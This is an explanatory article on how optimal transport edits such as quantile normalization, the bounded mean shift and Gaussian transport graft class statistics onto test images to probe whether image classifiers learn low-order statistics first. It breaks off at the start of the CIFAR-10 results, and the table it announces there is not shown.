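# Optimal transport and edited image statistics as a probe of what neural networks learn

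## Image statistics and how to test whether a network uses them

Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one probability distribution into another while moving the data as little as possible. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, applied it to image classifiers, the neural networks that sort pictures into categories such as "dog" or "ship". They edited the pictures of one category so that the set had the average pixel values and pixel correlations of another category. They then recorded which category a network assigned the edited pictures to at successive points in its training, to find out which regularities in images it relies on, and in what order. Their design reversed an experiment that Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, had run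 with synthetic images. Later work has extended both studies and found some of their limits.

### Classes as clouds of points

CIFAR-10, the dataset in many of these experiments, contains 32 × 32 pixel colour photographs of ten classes of object, such as airplanes, cats and ships. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so each image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Listing these numbers in a fixed order gives a vector, which is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. The ship images are samples from a probability distribution over this space, called the class-conditional distribution of ships. From here on, "pixel" means one of the 3,072 values.

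Suppose an image has two grey pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a class consists of four equally common images: (0.1, 0.3), (0.3, 0.1), (0.7, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.7). The mean is the average of each pixel over the class, here 0.5 for both. The variance of a pixel is its average squared distance from its mean, here 0.1 for both. The covariance of two pixels is the average product of their distances from their means, here 0.08. It is positive because in each image the pixels are either both darker or both brighter than their means.

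Knowing the covariance between two pixels helps predict one from the other. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025), a paper on image generation, introduces covariance through a bet on the value of an unseen second pixel. Someone who sees 0.9 in the first pixel and knows only the means, variances and covariance should guess 0.5 + (0.08 / 0.1) × 0.4 = 0.82 for the second. The true value is 0.7, so the guess is decent but not perfect.

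The marginal distribution of a pixel is its distribution without regard to the other pixels. Both pixels in the example have the same marginal, which gives the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 probability one quarter each. Randomly shuffling the second pixel's values among a large number of such images would leave both marginals unchanged but reduce the covariance to zero on average.

A moment is the average of a product of pixel values, and its order is the number of factors, counting repeats. The mean of the first pixel, E(x₁), has order one, E(x₁x₂) has order two and E(x₁²x₂) has order three. The pixels' marginal distributions determine every moment that involves a single pixel, such as E(x₁³), but not the mixed moments, which involve several pixels. Almost all image moments above first order are mixed.

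Moments have an awkward property: a set of bright images has large third-order moments merely because it is bright. Cumulants correct for this by subtracting what the lower orders already account for. At second order the cumulant is E(x₁x₂) − E(x₁)E(x₂), which in the example is 0.33 − 0.25 = 0.08, the covariance again. At third order it is

E(x₁x₂x₃) − E(x₁)E(x₂x₃) − E(x₂)E(x₁x₃) − E(x₃)E(x₁x₂) + 2E(x₁)E(x₂)E(x₃).

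In this literature, low-order statistics are means and covariances, and higher-order statistics are moments or cumulants of order three and above. Skewness and kurtosis are the rescaled third and fourth cumulants of a single pixel's values.

In two dimensions, a Gaussian, or normal, distribution looks like an elliptical cloud, densest in the middle. Its mean and covariance determine it completely, and all its cumulants above the second order are zero. Replacing a class of images with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance therefore preserves those two statistics and removes the class's higher-order cumulants.

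### What mean and covariance miss

We return to two pixels, each rescaled to have mean zero and variance one. For the first cloud, we draw both values independently from the standard Gaussian, which gives a round blob. For the second, we draw the first pixel's value from the same Gaussian and toss a coin to choose whether the second pixel gets that value or its negative. Every point then lies on one of two diagonals, so the cloud is an X.

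The blob and the X have the same marginals, and therefore the same means and variances. Both have zero covariance, since the two diagonals of the X cancel, and their third-order moments are zero by symmetry. They first differ at order four, where E(x₁²x₂²) is 1 for the blob and 3 for the X. *LeJEPA* (2025), a paper on training networks without labels, includes an X-shaped cloud with these properties and proves that matching any finite number of moments does not guarantee that two distributions are the same.

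Images can also have higher-order structure that no pair of pixels reveals. Suppose two pixels are independently black or white with equal probability, and a third is white exactly when the first two differ. Any two of the three are independent, so every covariance between them is zero, but the third-order cumulant is −1/8 (with black as 0 and white as 1). *Beyond Pairwise Connections* (2025), which studies brain networks, uses this case to show that a method built on covariances misses the dependence. A classifier could not distinguish such images from three independent random pixels using only means and covariances.

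Photographs are not this contrived, but they are far from Gaussian. However, a CIFAR-10 class has only 5,000 training images from which to estimate 3,072 means, about 4.7 million distinct variances and covariances, and about 4.8 billion distinct third-order moments. This is one reason most of the experiments focus on the first two orders.

### Low-order and low-level

A "low-order" statistic involves at most two pixel values at a time. "Low-level" is a looser term for properties such as colour, contrast and texture, which a viewer can notice without recognising any object. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), for instance, treats texture as a low-level cue that competes with the object's shape.

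The average colour of a class is both low-order and low-level, which is probably why people confuse the terms. Texture is low-level but not low-order, because pixel means and covariances alone do not determine it. In *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion*, Zhao and Simoncelli (2026) define a texture as a homogeneous region of repeated elements, like grass or bark. A standard hand-designed model needs about 3,000 distinct statistics, measured on filtered versions of the image, to imitate a colour texture, while their learned model needs 512.

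Low-order statistics need not be low-level. A covariance can relate pixels in opposite corners of an image, and a full set of covariances can encode a coarse outline. For example, Belrose and colleagues generated legible handwritten digits from little more than class means and covariances.

The mean and covariance here describe a set of images at fixed pixel positions, while a texture statistic usually averages over positions within one image. A single photograph therefore has a colour and a texture but no class covariance.

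### The distributional simplicity bias

A classifier is a function with many adjustable parameters, often millions, that takes the 3,072 numbers of an image and returns one probability per class. The loss measures how bad those probabilities are. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class, so a confident mistake gives a high loss. In each step of training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), an algorithm computes the loss on a small batch of labelled images and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. Belrose and colleagues trained for 65,536 steps with 128 images in each. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at some step, and researchers can use a series of checkpoints to examine the network as it was early in training.

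Accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly, normally measured on test images not used in training. With ten equally common classes, chance accuracy, from random guessing, is 10%. When images are edited to resemble another class but the edit has no effect, a good network still assigns them to their original class, so the baseline for the share assigned to the target class is well below 10%.

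Refinetti and colleagues proposed the central conjecture in this literature, which is that a parametric model trained on a classification task with SGD distinguishes its inputs using "increasingly higher-order input statistics as training progresses". They called this the distributional simplicity bias. If they are right, a network first separates ships from frogs by the difference between the class means, then also by the covariances, and only later by structure that the means and covariances don't capture.

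The conjecture concerns the data, whereas older claims that networks learn simple functions first concern the function that the network computes. Of these, readers most often confuse it with spectral bias, the tendency to learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) points out that spectral bias concerns the Fourier decomposition of the learned function, while the distributional bias concerns moments of the data, and that neither is a straightforward generalisation of the other. The paper also raises the deflationary possibility that networks simply favour patterns that are disproportionately frequent in the training data, and that low-order statistics happen to describe natural patterns well.

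In 2023, the evidence that networks learn low-order statistics first came from one toy model and from networks trained on CIFAR-10, and Refinetti and colleagues called the range of validity the key open question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, now states the claim without a qualifier for networks trained with SGD. The wider claim does have some new support. For example, Bardone, Merger and Goldt found the same order in networks that generate images by removing noise, in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026). But the claim depends on what it means for a network to "use" a statistic.

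### Available information and used information

Ships in CIFAR-10 typically have a blue background. Suppose a network labels bluer test images "ship" more often. It may be relying on average colour, or on the outline of a hull, which tends to appear against blue water. Ordinary test images cannot show which, because the two occur together in them. An experimenter can separate them by giving frogs the colours of ships, leaving the frog outlines unchanged, and checking how the network labels the edited images.

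A dataset can contain informative structure that a network doesn't use. In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, Batterman and Woodward (2025) plotted how often two pixels at a given offset are both white in black-and-white images of handwritten digits, and then how often three are. The three-pixel plots separate the digits noticeably better. This is evidence that higher-order statistics carry information about the class, but Batterman and Woodward leave open whether networks use it.

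Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that a variable can be readable from a network's internal activity without affecting its behaviour. They propose removing or changing the information and checking whether the behaviour changes as expected. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in networks that count objects in pictures. In the middle layers, replacing the activity at the objects' positions with activity from another image flipped the answer, even though the count was barely readable there. In the late layers, the count could be read accurately from those positions, but the same swap no longer affected the answer.

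High accuracy does not rule out reliance on a shortcut. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* reports one test in which readouts were fitted to digits whose texture always matched the label. These readouts got only 0.5% right once texture and shape disagreed, compared with 58.9% for readouts fitted to digits whose texture predicted the label no better than chance.

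Interventions have a weakness too, as Hu and colleagues stress, because the same effect can have several possible explanations. An edited image differs from anything in the training set, so a network may fail on it because it is unusual, not because a particular statistic has changed. A fall in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that statistic. The evidence is much stronger if the experimenter can correctly predict *which* wrong label the network will give.

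### Two criteria for use

Vision scientists have had a test of this general kind since 1962, when Béla Julesz conjectured that a set of local statistics measured by the human visual system determines how a texture looks. If that is right, two textures with the same statistics should look alike even if they differ in other ways. According to Zhao and Simoncelli, most texture models since then have worked by synthesising an image that matches the statistics of an original and comparing the two.

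Belrose and colleagues replaced the human observer with a neural network and stated two criteria for testing whether the network uses only statistics up to order k.

- **Grafting:** giving images of class A the statistics of class B, up to order k, should make the network treat them as members of class B.
- **Deletion:** removing the information in statistics above order k should not harm the network's performance.

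If a network uses only statistics up to order k = 2, it should classify frog images as ships once they are edited to have the means and covariances of ship images. It should also classify noise images with the same means and covariances as ships, as often as it does real ship images.

Grafting requires an edit that changes the chosen statistics and disturbs the rest of the image as little as possible, which optimal transport provides. Deletion removes the statistics above order k. For k = 2, setting all higher cumulants to zero works and gives a Gaussian. This fails for k = 3 and beyond because, as Refinetti and colleagues note, if any cumulant above the second is non-zero, infinitely many are. Belrose and colleagues instead use the maximum-entropy distribution, the most random one with the chosen statistics. It may still have higher-order structure, but only as much as the chosen statistics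 require.

The grafting and deletion tests guard against different mistakes. A network could pass the grafting test while still giving some weight to higher-order structure, as long as the low-order statistics outweighed it. It could pass the deletion test because low-order statistics are sufficient for it, even if on real photographs it relied on something else that usually agrees with them. Passing both is better evidence than passing either alone, but it isn't proof. A network that uses only low-order statistics should pass both, but other networks might too. The tests also don't identify which low-order statistic matters. A network that used only the overall colour of an image would respond to a graft of all 3,072 means just as readily as one that used each mean separately.

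Researchers can test whether a network uses particular image statistics in three ways. They can edit test images to carry another class's statistics, then count how many of them a network trained on ordinary images assigns to that class. They can use synthetic images that keep only chosen statistics, either to test a network trained on real images or, as Refinetti and colleagues did, to train a network that they then test on real ones. They can also train networks on images whose low-order statistics no longer differ between classes and measure how much harder learning becomes, as Quirke and Belrose (2025) did in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*.

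## How optimal transport changes the statistics of a set of images

Many rules would give frog images the statistics of ship images, but most would ruin the images. Optimal transport selects the rule that changes the images least. For the statistics in these experiments, that rule is simple enough to compute exactly.

### Monge's problem

The French mathematician Gaspard Monge posed the original optimal transport problem in 1781, for moving earth. In modern terms, the problem has a source distribution, a target distribution and a cost c(x, y) of moving a point from x to y. A transport map T sends each point x to a destination T(x) so that the destinations together have the target distribution. Monge's problem is to find the transport map with the smallest average cost, E[c(x, T(x))], where x is a random point from the source.

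In the image experiments, each point is an image, and the cost is the squared distance, the sum of the squared changes in all 3,072 pixel values. This cost is mathematically convenient but only a rough measure of how different two pictures look. For example, shifting a finely striped picture sideways by one pixel changes almost every value, though a viewer would barely notice.

A map sends each point to one place, so it cannot spread copies of one image over many different images. Leonid Kantorovich's later relaxation of the problem lets the mass at one point be split among several destinations. Quirke and Belrose use maps and assume that a solution exists for real image datasets.

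For two sets of n equally weighted images, Monge's problem is to match each source image to a different target image at the smallest total cost (Ferradans, Papadakis and colleagues, 2013, *Regularized Discrete Optimal Transport*). There are n! possible matchings, but the Hungarian algorithm, which Peyré (2025) describes in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, finds the best one in a number of operations that grows only as n³. This makes it feasible to match the 5,000 frog images to the 5,000 ship images in CIFAR-10's training set.

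Transporting the frogs to the full distribution of ship images would replace every frog with a photograph of a ship. If a network then classified these images as ships, we would learn nothing about which statistics it relies on. The experiments therefore match only some statistics of the ships, such as the means, while changing the frogs as little as possible.

### Matching the values of one pixel

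If one pixel position has the values 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 in three frog images and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 in three ship images, matching the values in order of size sends 0.1 to 0.3, 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.6 to 0.9. The squared differences add up to 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.22. Swapping the first two targets, so that 0.1 goes to 0.5 and 0.2 goes to 0.3, raises the total to 0.16 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.26.

The same happens with any numbers. Take two source values x < x′ and two target values y < y′. The crossed matching costs more than the ordered one by

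(x − y′)² + (x′ − y)² − (x − y)² − (x′ − y′)² = 2(x′ − x)(y′ − y),

which is always positive. In the example it is 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04. Any matching that departs from sorted order contains at least one crossed pair, and uncrossing that pair lowers the cost. Repeating this step ends at the sorted matching, which is therefore the cheapest.

Peyré proves the result for every strictly convex cost, where doubling the length of a move more than doubles its cost. It can fail for concave costs, where one long move and one short move can cost less than two medium ones. If the cost were the square root of the distance, the crossed matching in the example would have the lower total cost, since √0.4 + √0.1 ≈ 0.95 is less than √0.2 + √0.3 ≈ 1.00.

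Sorting leads directly to a formula. Let F(x) be the share of source values at or below x, and let G⁻¹(r) be the smallest target value such that at least a share r of the target values lie at or below it. The optimal map is

T(x) = G⁻¹(F(x)).

This map, which statisticians call the quantile map, finds the rank of a value in the source and returns the value with the same rank in the target. In the example, F(0.2) = 2/3 and G⁻¹(2/3) = 0.5. Image editors have long used the same map for histogram specification, which gives the grey levels of one photograph a chosen distribution. Delon, Rabin and Gousseau (2009), in *Transportation Distances on the Circle and Applications*, point out that histogram specification is one-dimensional optimal transport.

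Coordinatewise quantile normalization (CQN) applies a separate quantile map at each of the 3,072 pixel positions, ranking each value against the values at the same position in the other images of its class. Belrose and colleagues used it to give images of one class the pixel marginals of another. Since the squared distance between two images is a sum over pixels, and each map minimises its own term, CQN makes the smallest average squared change of any edit that gives every pixel its target marginal. Its outputs are values that occur in the target class, so they stay within the permitted range.

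The quantile map gives tied pixel values the same output, so an exact match to the target marginal needs an additional rule for breaking ties. Ties are common because image files usually store each value as one of 256 levels. Among 5,000 images, about 20 share each level at a given pixel on average, and many more may share pure white. If a pixel is pure white in 30% of the source images, the map gives all of those images the target's highest value at that pixel, and the edited marginal misses the target.

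CQN gives each pixel the target's mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis, so a network that responds to a CQN edit may be responding to how much a pixel varies rather than to its mean.

The quantile map never reverses the order of two values, so an image that was among the brightest at a given pixel remains among the brightest there. Belrose and colleagues say that this leaves the correlations between pixels largely intact. They illustrate this with a picture of a Pekinese dog whose pixels they normalized to the marginals of goldfish photographs. The grass becomes slightly darker and the fur reddish, but the picture is still plainly of a dog.

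How well CQN preserves correlations depends on the shapes of the marginals. If the target marginal is a shifted and stretched copy of the source marginal at every pixel, CQN preserves the correlations exactly. Otherwise it can destroy them. The earlier class of four two-pixel images, (0.1, 0.3), (0.3, 0.1), (0.7, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.7), has covariance 0.08. Suppose that in the target class each pixel takes the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 equally often. CQN turns the four images into (0, 0.1), (0.1, 0), (0.2, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.2). This keeps every rank the same but reduces the covariance to exactly zero.

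### Moving only the mean

The simplest way to change only the mean of a pixel is to add the same number to its value in every image. This leaves all variances, covariances and higher cumulants unchanged, because they don't depend on where the values are centred. It is also the optimal transport solution if nothing limits the values. But pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, and a uniform shift can push some of them outside this range.

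The bounded shift is the cheapest edit that respects the limits. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the values of one pixel position across n images and m the desired mean. The task is to choose new values y₁, …, yₙ between 0 and 1, with average m, that make the sum of the squared changes (yᵢ − xᵢ)² as small as possible. Wang and Lu (2015), in *Projection onto the capped simplex*, solve this problem in a slightly different form, with a fixed sum in place of a fixed mean. Their optimality conditions state that

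yᵢ − xᵢ = γ + aᵢ − bᵢ,

where γ is one constant for all images, aᵢ ≥ 0 can differ from zero only if yᵢ = 0, and bᵢ ≥ 0 can differ from zero only if yᵢ = 1.

Under these conditions, every value that ends strictly inside the range moves by the same amount γ, because evening out two unequal moves would keep the mean and lower the sum of squares. A value that ends at 1 has moved by at most γ, so xᵢ + γ is at least 1. Similarly, xᵢ + γ is at most 0 for a value that ends at 0. The solution is therefore to add γ to every value and clip the results to the range from 0 to 1, with γ chosen to give the right mean after clipping. Since the clipped mean rises steadily with γ, a computer can find γ by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.

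For example, suppose the values are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 and the desired mean is 0.7. The current mean is 0.567, so a uniform shift would add 0.133 to each value, taking 0.9 to 1.033. Clipping that value to 1 and leaving the others at 0.333 and 0.733 gives a mean of 0.689, which is too low. For the mean to be 0.7, the other two values must add up to 2.1 − 1 = 1.1. They originally add up to 0.8, so each increases by 0.15, giving 0.35, 0.75 and 1.0.

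Belrose and colleagues prove the same rule, but the pseudocode printed with their proof contains slips. One line computes the sum of the values instead of their mean, so a literal implementation would return negative numbers for this example.

When no value reaches a limit, the bounded shift changes only first-order statistics. Clipping squeezes the extreme values together, which also reduces the variance slightly, from 0.082 to 0.072 in the example. The bounded shift never has a higher transport cost than CQN, because CQN must reach the same target mean within the same permitted range and also match the rest of the marginal.

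### Changing means and covariances together

Neither CQN nor the bounded shift takes any account of the target's covariances. To graft those as well, the edit has to combine pixels. Let m be the vector of the 3,072 source means and C the source covariance matrix, a square table with the variances of the pixels on its diagonal and the covariances of all pairs elsewhere. Let m′ and C′ be the target's mean and covariance matrix. Gaussian transport is the map

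T(x) = m′ + A(x − m), with A = S⁻¹ (S C′ S)^½ S⁻¹,

where S is the symmetric square root of C, the matrix for which SS = C, and the power ½ also denotes this kind of square root. The map subtracts the source mean from an image, multiplies the result by the matrix A and adds the target mean. Each new pixel value is thus a weighted sum of all 3,072 old ones, plus a constant.

With a single pixel, S is the source standard deviation σ, and the formula reduces to T(x) = m′ + (σ′/σ)(x − m). This shifts the values to the target mean m′ and rescales them to the target standard deviation σ′.

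The mean of the edited images is m′, because x − m averages to zero. Their covariance matrix is A C A, since multiplying centred vectors by a symmetric matrix A multiplies their covariance matrix by A on both sides. Substituting the formula for A and writing C as SS gives

A C A = S⁻¹ (S C′ S)^½ S⁻¹ · S S · S⁻¹ (S C′ S)^½ S⁻¹ = S⁻¹ (S C′ S) S⁻¹ = C′,

which is the target covariance.

Many other matrices would produce the same covariance. If C and C′ are both the identity matrix, for example, any rotation of the cloud of images preserves the covariance. A quarter turn would move almost every image, but the formula makes A the identity, which moves none. In one dimension, the optimal map keeps the values in order. Peyré presents the counterpart for many dimensions, Brenier's theorem, which states that the optimal map for the squared distance is the gradient of a convex function. A linear map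 meets this condition only if its matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so it stretches or shrinks the cloud along perpendicular axes without rotating or reflecting it. If C and C′ are invertible, the formula for A gives the only such matrix that produces the target covariance.

A two-pixel example shows the difference in average squared change. Let the source covariance C be the identity [[1, 0], [0, 1]], the target covariance C′ be [[2, 1], [1, 2]], and the means be equal. S is then the identity, and A is the square root of C′, about [[1.366, 0.366], [0.366, 1.366]]. A stretches the cloud by √3 ≈ 1.73 along the direction in which both pixels brighten together and leaves the direction in which one brightens and the other darkens unchanged. The average squared change is the trace of C plus the trace of C′ minus twice the trace of A (the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries),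 which is 2 + 4 − 5.464 = 0.536.

Statistical software often produces correlated numbers with a different matrix, the Cholesky factor, here about [[1.414, 0], [0.707, 1.225]]. Its first output depends only on the first pixel and its second output on both. This gives exactly the same covariance, but the transport cost is 2 + 4 − 2 × (1.414 + 1.225) = 0.722, about 35% more than the optimal map's. Renumbering the pixels also changes the edit. Peyré treats the general version, which transports one coordinate at a time, and notes that it is usually not optimal.

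### The guarantee for real photographs

If both classes were Gaussian, T would be the full optimal transport map between them. For photographs, Belrose and colleagues rely on Dowson and Landau's 1982 result that T still produces the target mean and covariance for any source distribution with finite variances, and does so with the smallest possible average squared change.

The reason is that the cost depends on very little. The average squared change between the original and the edited images equals

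|m − m′|² + trace(C) + trace(C′) − 2 trace(K),

where K contains the covariances between original and edited pixel values. Suppose some other edit, however complicated, reached the target mean and covariance more cheaply than T. One could then draw Gaussian pairs of "original" and "edited" images with the same C, C′ and K. Their average squared change would be the same, so they would provide a cheaper way of transporting one Gaussian to the other than the optimal one, which is impossible.

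The edited frogs have the ships' mean and covariance but, in general, not their full distribution, because T is the full transport map only in special cases. *Concentration bounds for linear Monge mapping estimation and optimal transport domain adaptation* (Flamary, Lounici and Ferrari, 2019) proves that T is the full map when the target distribution is an affine image of the source, with a symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive. For example, the source could be a crescent-shaped cloud of points and the target a stretched copy of it. Frogs and ships are presumably not related this way, which is useful for grafting because the experiment would test nothing if the edit fully reproduced the ships' distribution.

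The theorem promises nothing about orders three and above. The third-order cumulants of the edited images are those of the frogs after mixing by A:

κ′(a, b, c) = sum over i, j, k of A(a, i) A(b, j) A(c, k) κ(i, j, k).

The ships influence these numbers only through their mean and covariance, as the experiment requires, but the frogs' higher-order statistics still change. Skewness and kurtosis would stay the same if each image had only one pixel, but with thousands of pixels, each new value combines the old ones, which changes these statistics. The optimal transport map minimises the change in pixel values, but a small change in pixel values can still come with a large change in some higher-order statistics.

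### What each edit disturbs

The comparison in the table uses the four two-pixel images from above. Each pixel's target marginal again has the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, so the target mean is 0.3 and the target variance is 0.125. We also assume that the two pixels are uncorrelated in the target class. The average squared change is summed over both pixels.

| | Bounded shift | CQN | Gaussian transport |
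|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.3) becomes | (0, 0.07) | (0, 0.1) | (−0.2, 0.3) |
| (0.3, 0.1) becomes | (0.07, 0) | (0.1, 0) | (0.3, −0.2) |
| (0.7, 0.9) becomes | (0.47, 0.67) | (0.2, 0.9) | (0.3, 0.8) |
| (0.9, 0.7) becomes | (0.67, 0.47) | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.3) |
| Mean of each pixel (was 0.5) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Variance of each pixel (was 0.1) | 0.077 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Covariance (was 0.08) | 0.066 | 0 | 0 |
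| Average squared change | 0.087 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

The bounded shift changes the images least and keeps most of the covariance. CQN matches the target covariance here by coincidence. It doesn't use the target's covariance and would return the same four images if the target's pixels were perfectly correlated. Gaussian transport matches the covariance by design but gives the wrong marginals, with each pixel now taking the values −0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8.

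Two of the edited images contain the value −0.2, which is darker than black (0). Gaussian transport uses an affine map, whose output is unbounded, so it can push pixels out of the valid range when the target is more variable or lies closer to either end of that range. Clipping −0.2 to 0 would raise the mean of each pixel from 0.3 to 0.35 and change the covariance.

Pixel values outside the valid range can also reveal an image's class. Quirke and Belrose applied the Gaussian map to training images, giving every class the mean and covariance of a Wasserstein barycentre, a kind of average distribution. They point out that the valid images fill a box, and that using a separate affine map for each class slants this box differently, which a sufficiently expressive network may learn to recognise. They also tried optimising the dataset's pixels directly, passing them through a function whose output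 always stays in the valid range. This method edits a given dataset but doesn't produce a map for new images.

Gaussian transport can also amplify variation that is weak in the source class. In the example's source class, the two pixels mostly brighten and darken together, so the variance is 0.18 along their common direction and only 0.02 along the direction of their difference. The target has a variance of 0.125 in both directions. The map therefore multiplies the common component by √(0.125 / 0.18) ≈ 0.83 and the difference between the pixels by √(0.125 / 0.02) = 2.5.

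Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, so there are thousands of directions along which a class of images hardly varies, and part of that variation may be noise or compression error. Where the target class varies more than the source class along such a direction, optimal transport magnifies the variation, which appears as speckle in the edited images. Ferradans and colleagues report that when optimal transport recolours a photograph, the irregular map similarly amplifies noise in flat areas.

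Because of such artefacts, a network that fails to assign Gaussian-transported frogs to the ship class is not necessarily ignoring covariances.

### The cost of covariances

The edits need different amounts of information about the target. For a 32 × 32 colour image, the bounded shift requires 3,072 constants, and CQN requires a table of 256 output levels for each colour channel of each pixel, about 790,000 numbers. Gaussian transport requires a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix, or 9.4 million entries. Every ordered pair of classes has its own map, so ten classes need 90 maps.

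Gaussian transport is the only one of the three that becomes impractical as images grow. An image of width w has d = 3w² values, so the covariance matrix has d² entries, and computing the matrix square roots takes a number of operations proportional to d³. Belrose and colleagues state that memory therefore grows with the fourth power of the image width and computation with the sixth, so doubling the width multiplies memory by 16 and computation by 64. A 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 values, so each covariance matrix has about 150 million entries and takes roughly 600 megabytes at the usual four bytes per number. At 224 × 224, a common size for classifiers of larger photographs, each matrix would have almost 23 billion entries and take about 91 gigabytes.

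The method takes little compute for small images. Belrose and colleagues' most demanding second-order procedure took about 65 seconds and 29 gigabytes of memory on one graphics processor for some 200,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels, and Gaussian transport needed less. They report that standard numerical libraries crashed on the very large covariance matrices of high-resolution datasets, and they used images no larger than 64 × 64 pixels.

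The number of photographs is a second limit, and for many datasets it is the stricter one. The formula for A divides by the source standard deviation along every direction, so none of the estimated standard deviations can be zero. Flamary and colleagues note that this takes at least as many source images as there are pixel values in an image (in fact one more, because the mean must also be estimated from the images). At 224 × 224, this requires more than 150,000 photographs per class. To work at 64 × 64, Belrose and colleagues assembled CIFARNet, a new dataset with 20,000 images in each of ten classes that roughly match those of CIFAR-10. Each class has about 1.6 images per pixel value, the same ratio as in CIFAR-10.

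That is enough to compute the formula, but not enough for accurate estimates. With 1.6 samples per dimension and a true variance of exactly 1 in every direction, random matrix theory predicts that the estimated variances would range from about 0.05 to 3.2. The underestimates are harmful because the map would stretch new images by a factor of more than four along some of those directions to correct a deficit that does not exist.

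The remedy is shrinkage, which replaces the estimated covariance matrix with a weighted average of itself and a simpler matrix, such as a multiple of the identity. This raises the smallest variances and lowers the largest. Belrose and colleagues used a published formula for the optimal weights for large matrices. Flamary and colleagues gave the identity matrix a weight of only one millionth on their image data, which prevents division by zero but corrects little else. With any shrinkage, the edited images match the measured covariance of the target class only approximately.

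These compromises make it possible to estimate the affine map from a few thousand images. Flamary and colleagues prove that its estimation error falls in proportion to 1/√n as the number of images n grows. For optimal transport maps in general, they cite a lower bound on the error that falls only as n^(−1/d). With d = 3,072 and n = 5,000, that factor is still 0.997, so thousands of photographs barely reduce the bound. Their guarantee for the affine map assumes that the variance in every direction stays above a fixed minimum. Photographs satisfy this assumption poorly, so the error for real images may be larger than the theorem suggests.

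Restricting the map further reduces the computation even more. Flamary and colleagues show that when images have the same statistics at every position, A becomes a convolution, which applies the same filter at every location and can be estimated quickly with Fourier transforms. Many photographs violate this assumption, since skies tend to be at the top and objects near the centre. A convolution also cannot transfer a class's coarse outline from one set of images to another.

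## Test images edited to carry another class's statistics

Belrose and colleagues trained their networks on unedited labelled images and edited only the test images. At checkpoints throughout training, they tested each network on images of one class edited to have the statistics of another, and counted how often it predicted the second class. They used the bounded shift and CQN to transfer first-order statistics, and Gaussian transport to transfer means and covariances together. Because training included no edited images, the networks could not have learned to link the side effects of an edit with a class.

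### Datasets, networks and training

The experiment covered five datasets with ten classes each: CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes), Street View House Numbers (SVHN, digits from photographs) and CIFARNet. Belrose and colleagues drew CIFARNet's 200,000 photographs from ImageNet-21K, a very large labelled collection, and favoured broad categories to get more images. They resized the photographs to 64 × 64 pixels without cropping, which squashes any that aren't square.

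Belrose and colleagues trained three families of network. ConvNeXt V2 is a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across the image. Swin Transformer V2 divides the image into patches and learns how much weight each patch should give to others nearby. They chose these two because a recent large comparison of image networks had found they performed best on a variety of tasks. They trained both at five sizes, named Atto, Femto, Pico, Nano and Tiny. The smallest published Swin V2 was a Tiny, so they built the four smaller sizes themselves, copying the widths of the corresponding ConvNeXts.

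They trained ConvNeXt and Swin with AdamW, a relative of SGD that adapts the step size for each parameter. The learning rate, which scales every step, rose to 0.001 over the first 2,000 steps (the warm-up) and then declined linearly. To check that the results did not depend on these choices, they trained the third family, the convolutional RegNet-Y, without warm-up, using SGD plus momentum, which averages each step with earlier ones.

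Training lasted 65,536 steps with 128 images in each, or about 168 passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Before each step, the training code randomly flipped and cropped the images and distorted them with RandAugment, a standard recipe that includes changes of brightness, contrast and colour. Such changes blur the differences between class means, so the networks probably relied on low-order statistics somewhat less than they would have after training without these changes.

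The 90 class-to-class maps of Gaussian transport give each test image nine possible edited versions.

### What scores above and below chance mean

This experiment measures target-class accuracy, the share of edited images that a network assigns to the class whose statistics they carry. Random guessing would give 10%, but an edit that does nothing should give much less.

Consider one frog photograph and its nine edited versions. If the edits have no effect, the network gives the same answer to all nine. When that answer is "frog", none of the nine counts as a success. When it is another class, say "cat", exactly one does, namely the version with the statistics of cats. If the network gives the source class for a share s of all images, its average score is therefore

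(1 − s) / 9.

An untrained network that guesses at random has s = 10% and scores 10%. A trained network with s = 90% scores 1.1%.

The formula holds for any response that doesn't depend on the choice of target, including the response to images that the edit has ruined. A network that classifies every edited image as a frog scores 10%. A network that never predicts the source class scores 11.1%, the maximum under the formula. A score far above 11% must therefore come from something in the edit that is specific to the target class.

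A score well below 10% indicates that the network has returned to the source class. If a network scores 4% and its answers don't depend on the target, it still recognises the source class in 64% of the edited images. If the edits still pulled it slightly towards the target, the share would be higher than 64%, because that pull would account for some of the 4%. A low score could also mean that the edits push the network away from the target class and towards a third one, but it is hard to see why they would.

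Belrose and colleagues also plotted the cross-entropy loss, with the target class as the correct answer. The loss reflects the network's confidence as well as which class it ranks first. A network that gives every class a probability of 10% has a loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.3. If it instead gives the source class a probability close to 1 and the target class 0.001, the loss is 6.9.

### Results on CIFAR-10

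On CIFAR-10, every type of network scored substantially above 10% at some point in training. The table shows when in training the main results occurred.
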